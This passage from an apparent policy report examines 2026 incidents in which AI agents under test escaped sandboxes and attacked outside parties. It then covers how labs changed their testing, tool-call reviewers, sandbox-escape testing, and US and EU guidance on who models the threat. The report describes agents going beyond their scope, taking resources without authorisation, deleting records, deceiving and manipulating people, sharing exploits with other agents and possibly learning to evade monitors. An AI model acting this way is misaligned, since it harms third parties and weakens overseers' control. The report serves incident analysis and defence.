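If the result holds up, tests without a product's usual restraints greatly overstate what an ordinary ChatGPT or Codex user should expect. They are still the right tests for the developer's own research systems, which often run without those restraints. They also matter to a company that builds its own agent, because if the expenses assistant uses OpenAI's model with the company's own software and instructions, it won't automatically have ChatGPT's restraints.

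How much a hundredfold reduction helps also depends on how many agents are in use. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredth of that is seven. OpenAI's experiments did not replay the incident, so this figure is only an illustration. But even one agent that finds a way out may be enough if it can tell others.

The reduction may also depend on the kind of restraint a harness provides. Instructions work only if the model follows them, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes went out of scope even when AISI had stated the scope explicitly. Efroni's benchmark tests a harder case, whether warnings in a prompt can prevent shortcuts that the prompt's writer did not anticipate.

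A harness can also check actions before they happen. Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which another model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI tested this reviewer on runs from the incident and found, in preliminary experiments, that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The reviewer might have been less useful against the message board, which required no elevated permissions.

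A team should therefore test its agent both as a complete product and with its restraints removed. Together, the tests show how much the team relies on the restraints and whether that reliance is justified. If an agent attacks shared services in a third of runs without restraints and in none with them, a small change to the agent's instructions could bring the attacks back.

### When the test causes the harm

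Red-teamers create conditions in which an agent may do damage. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity tests favour persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Testers also often switch off safeguards to see what a model can do. If the test environment is connected to real systems, as it was in several of the summer's incidents, people outside the test bear some of the risk.

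AISI had seen a smaller example before its July incident. Its study of cheating, published on 21 July, describes a test that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, and AISI strengthened its systems.

Four days after that study came out, agents in another AISI test began acting against real people and organisations. AISI's response to the first event had protected AISI better than it protected others. AISI later acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

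Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI have since changed how they run tests, though some of the changes were still plans when they announced them.

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None by default; testers verify this before each evaluation | High-risk work may use only a cached service, where a task needs it | Staff must justify access each time; finer network controls planned |
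| Before a run | The model tries to escape under supervision; testers confirm that the task is solvable | Automated security tests of research systems, in development | Extra checks that tasks are correct and solvable |
| During a run | Software blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person | Wider monitoring, with decoys that act as tripwires | Monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions, planned |
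| Stopping | A breach of scope ends the run | Tools to halt every run of a given kind, in development | Limits set in advance on how far out-of-scope behaviour can go |

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models while it put its measures in place, and briefly paused its own tests. It admits that it had largely relied on a single defence, the configuration of the test environment. It searched recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

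Testing whether a model can escape its sandbox is risky, so Anthropic advises partners to have the model first analyse the sandbox's configuration without touching it. The model then tries to escape, with no internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. If it succeeds, it must stop and report the escape. In March 2026, four months before the incidents, AISI published a benchmark for measuring such escapes safely.

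Stopping a run early protects outsiders but limits what testers can learn. If software ends the task at the first attempt to leave the sandbox, testers can't find out whether the agent would have turned back or gone on to attack a company. A simulation with no real systems behind it can answer that question more safely, though less realistically. During training, a model might also learn to evade whatever stops it, and Anthropic modified its training monitor to avoid encouraging this.

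Testers also need to clean up between runs, as the reused accounts in AISI's incident showed. Vaid's experiments suggest that even a rejected cheat can spread if other agents see it. A test that starts with another agent's notes in the environment doesn't measure what an agent does unprompted.

OpenAI plans to make red-teaming continuous by having its own models regularly check whether the security properties of its research systems still hold, such as whether a sandbox is still cut off from the internet. It is conducting the first assessments through its existing red-team processes and working towards agents that test more autonomously. It recommends the same approach to other organisations because several unrelated changes over a few weeks can open a security gap that no single change would have created.

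For the expenses assistant, this could mean a testing agent that tries every night to file a claim without approval in a copy of the finance system. A nightly test would catch a broken control much sooner than an annual review. But the testing agent would need logins and permission to attack, so the company would have to include it in the threat model too. It might also share blind spots with the assistant if both used the same model.

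## Who is responsible for modelling the threat?

At least four parties each hold part of the information needed for a complete threat model: the model's developer, the company that deploys the agent, the outside tester, and the third party whose systems the agent may reach. For example, a company can test its expenses assistant every night without learning anything about a supplier's website that the assistant visits, and the supplier may not know the assistant exists. Official guidance deals mostly with developers and deployers, and most of it is voluntary.

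### What each party can see and change

| Party | Can usually see | Can usually change | Often cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, test results and much of the model's written reasoning | The model, its filters and its default instructions | The logins and services a customer has connected |
| Deploying company | The agent's task, permissions and logs | Permissions, spending limits and approvals | How training shaped the model |
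| Outside tester | Behaviour in its own tests, sometimes with safeguards off | The test scenarios | Everyday use, and connections that nobody has mentioned |
| Third party | Activity on its own systems | Its own defences | Whose agent it is and what task it has |

The developer knows the model best but can't predict every workplace where it will be used. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending business. With newer models and better oversight, the agent did much better than before in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

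The deploying company is better placed to foresee problems like these, provided it knows which agents it has. TechInformed reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had found unknown AI agents in their systems, and 65% had experienced an incident involving agents in the previous year. The security vendor Token Security commissioned the survey, so the figures may be too high. Even a much lower figure would mean that many companies have agents missing from their threat models.

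An outside tester and a developer each depend on what the other tells them. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular caught their misunderstanding about internet access before agents reached real companies. Communication can also fail within a single company. OpenAI built, ran and tested the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but its staff's warnings didn't reach the people who decided whether testing could resume.

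The third party has the least information because it usually has no relationship with the agent's owner. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, but it could not tell from its records which model was responsible or that the agents wanted material about a test. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target. It is an AI company that uses AI in its defences, which may have made detection easier. None of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report had noticed anything, and a small supplier would probably do no better.

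A third party can replace stolen logins and fix its own weaknesses, but it can't narrow the agent's task or switch the agent off. The companies that can do those things therefore need to include the third party's interests in their threat models.

### What the joint agency guidance asks for

The most widely backed official guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) released on 1 May with the NSA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their other partners. It sorts the risks into five groups:

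- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent, and thereby gains the power to change contracts and approve payments.
- Design and configuration: the system has an insecure set-up. A customer-support agent might keep relying on a permission check from start-up after an attacker has taken over one of its components.
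- Behaviour: the agent acts in unexpected ways, or somebody manipulates it.
- Structure: connections between agents and tools let a small fault spread. Agents that keep passing an unclear task to one another can overload the system, then accept each other's invented results.
- Accountability: nobody can establish what caused an action. If several agents contribute to a mistaken payment, scattered logs may hide which one went wrong.

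The behaviour and structure groups both include harm with no attacker, such as when an agent disables security updates to maximise uptime. The five groups are therefore a useful check on a threat list that consists mainly of attacks.

The agencies give their advice on threat modelling in a section on deployment, which they address mainly to vendors and operators. They recommend using up-to-date risk catalogues, such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS, and testing the procedures for containing a compromised agent. They also want regular outside reviews of systems with extensive privileges. Developers should anticipate threats when they design an agent, and both developers and vendors should use threat models to choose their test scenarios.

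The agencies acknowledge that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models concentrate on weaknesses in the models, so some attacks unique to agents may be missing. For a fuller picture, they suggest System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts use it to look for harm that arises from interactions between people, software and safeguards, even if no single part is faulty. The analysis doesn't have to start with an intruder, so it suits cases where an agent causes harm without being attacked.

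The agencies tell each organisation to define "legal accountability and risk ownership" in its policies. They also say that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide when a person's approval is necessary. This advice is sensible within one company, but a deployer's policy doesn't bind the model's developer or give a supplier any say in what the agent may do on the supplier's website.

When the agencies write about third parties, they mostly mean suppliers whose tools could introduce risks into the system. They pay much less attention to outsiders whom the agent could harm. An appendix comes closest, advising organisations to use only components whose risks the owner understands and accepts, "including possible external effects", though the owner may be accepting a risk to someone else.

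The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An expenses assistant that reads a whole mailbox and files claims for money is unlikely to qualify. But the guidance has no legal force, and the agencies disclaim liability for losses from relying on it.

### Do the American practices neglect victims?

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published more specific advice on agents that overstep during training and testing. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices and uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during AI tests.

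The agencies build the practices around a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or safeguards. They don't count an action as uninstructed if it results from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor. The definition covers an agent that causes harm without an attacker, a case that is hard to place in many threat lists. As well as hacking, it includes unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and the movement of physical machinery. The agencies also want organisations to prepare for near-misses, which would include an agent's failed attempt to reach the internet.

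Several of the practices address what went wrong in the summer. Developers should discard infrastructure after one use where possible, restrict communication between agents to intended channels, and route any network access through a monitored gateway. They should assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They should also set criteria for judging an incident's severity and build ways to stop agents quickly. In June, on-call staff at OpenAI saw a test's agents misuse the package store and had to judge whether the test should continue.

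In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (3 December), Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The piece is almost certainly about the October practices.

The criticism is too strong if it means the agencies forgot about victims. They ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, share information publicly, and set up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents and send information.

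The criticism is fairer when it concerns whom the practices serve. The agencies wrote the practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, though they say deployers may also be able to apply them. They define a control incident by the operator's rules, not by what the owner of the affected system has allowed. If an employee tells the expenses assistant to do something that a supplier's website forbids, the action isn't a control incident because the assistant was instructed to do it, even though the supplier would regard it as misuse.

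A reporting channel also helps only if the victim knows whom to contact. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it had no reason to choose OpenAI's channel over any other developer's. The practices would help most when the attacker had already identified itself to the victim.

CISA has issued separate advice for defenders. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, writes that CISA knows of intrusions by AI agents at government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agency wants these organisations to tighten access controls and authorise responses in advance, which should let staff contain an intrusion without waiting for permission. This advice weakens the claim that the government as a whole has neglected victims, but it still leaves third parties to defend themselves against agents they know very little about.

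NIST has not finished dividing up responsibility for this work. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The bulletin lists clarifying responsibilities across "model developers, deployers, and users" as one of the future tasks. The quoted list omits third parties who use none of these products.

NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative and is planning separate sets of security controls for single agents and for systems of several agents. The separation makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, because a control that stops one agent may not stop a group of agents that share their discoveries. But if the controls cover only the deployer's own systems, they will change little for the third party.

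### Why the EU puts the main burden on model providers

The European Union's AI Act is binding, including on companies outside the EU that sell there. It has separate rules for AI systems, which it classifies by intended use, and for general-purpose models such as those behind most agents. Most of the duties for systems apply only to "high-risk" uses, in areas such as education and the administration of justice, so they probably wouldn't cover an expenses assistant. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

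The rules for general-purpose models therefore matter more for now. Providers of the models that pose the greatest risks must evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to regulators. The Act does not require them to send those reports to the company whose systems an agent entered.

Gardhouse and colleagues find that relatively little of the Act itself addresses malicious misuse. The detailed demands are in a code of practice for providers of general-purpose models, which sets out extensive measures to prevent misuse and protect security. Providers can choose whether to follow the code, but they must meet the legal duties it explains. The heaviest burden therefore falls on the provider, which can retrain the model but can't see which logins a customer has given it.

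Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act was written on the assumption that an AI system would have clear limits once in use, fairly stable risks and a clear division of roles among the people responsible. Agents make all three assumptions less reliable. A deployer needs information that only the model provider has, and the provider may know little about the deployer's tools. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem" and argue that duties to disclose information do not solve it. They also expect enforcement to be difficult, because the EU's AI Office and national authorities share the work and may lack the necessary expertise.

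There is a good case for starting with model providers, because a few of them supply a very large number of companies, so one improvement to a model can protect many deployers and third parties. But retraining a model won't help much if a company gives its agent write access to every mailbox.

The summer's incidents happened in tests, and the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' internal testing.

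Other wording in the Act supports the opposite reading. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and providers of the riskiest models must deal with risks that arise during development. A company could reply that it meant to test in a simulation, so the real-world exception shouldn't apply merely because an agent escaped the simulation. That reply is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, than for the unreleased research model that accounted for most of the activity at Hugging Face.

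The European Commission may soon have to take a position on who is responsible. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

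### Which duties are binding?

| Rules or guidance | Main audience | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on adopting agents | Developers, vendors and operators | Voluntary |
| American practices for control incidents | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | Voluntary |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Model providers | Binding, with a dispute over internal tests |
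| EU code of practice | Model providers | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Mainly providers and deployers of those systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US incident reporting for critical infrastructure | Operators of critical infrastructure | Law passed, detailed rules pending |

General laws on hacking, negligence and personal data may also apply, whatever the status of the rules for AI.

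The last row of the table affects third parties directly. Pending US rules would require operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks on their systems. In September, Poireault (2026) reported in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that the rules should move forward soon but that important details were uncertain. If an AI developer's agent broke into a power company, the company could therefore have a duty to report the intrusion to the US government, while the developer had only voluntary practices to follow. The power company would also know less than the developer about why the intrusion happened.

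### Grading the incidents and disclosing them

Developers' disclosures can give third parties some of the information they lack, but only if the disclosures are complete and comparable. The Institute for Security and Technology tried to rate the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI on a common scale for loss of control. The scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms that keep an AI system under control.

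The institute uses "indicator" for a kind of behaviour that would be worrying and "indication" for documented evidence of that behaviour. An incident reaches Level 2 when it moves from a test environment to live systems and several indications point to the same indicator. The institute placed the summer's incidents at this level because agents in all of them acquired resources without authorisation. It considered AISI's case the most worrying because the agent also deceived and manipulated people.

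The grade depends on what counts as leaving a test. Although the agents reached live systems and real people, they were still working on tests and had no customers. The institute acknowledges the testing but treats the behaviour as having appeared in deployment. Level 2 reasonably describes how far the effects spread, but it isn't evidence that agents in ordinary products behave this way. The institute published its assessment on 6 August, before OpenAI and Anthropic released their fuller accounts.

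The three conditions that the institute found in every incident are more useful for a threat model. Some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Developers, deployers and testers can all look for these conditions in their own systems without agreeing on an incident's level. Before the incidents, in April and June 2025, the institute ran exercises about an AI developer losing control of a model, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

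In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, published on the institute's website, Verma (2026) argued that detection still hasn't kept pace, even though AI companies quickly tightened containment after the summer. A developer can't warn a third party about an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

The institute found that the organisations disclosed different amounts of detail, and it judged AISI's report the most comprehensive. The institute asks what a standard disclosure form should contain, but doesn't propose one. It also wants to know who else the agents affected, how the agents worked together and what the test prompts said. The prompts matter because they could show whether an agent ignored a clear limit or nobody had set one.

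The first disclosures were also incomplete. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, reported in September that both companies had acknowledged that the incidents went further than they first said. Anthropic's July report, for instance, did not mention the deleted records. A third party that assessed the threat in July relied on an account that the developers later had to revise.

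Some outsiders have tried to get more information through political and legal pressure. According to the institute, by early August advocacy groups had asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation, and a House subcommittee had requested a briefing from OpenAI. A group of state attorneys general had also told the company to preserve its records.
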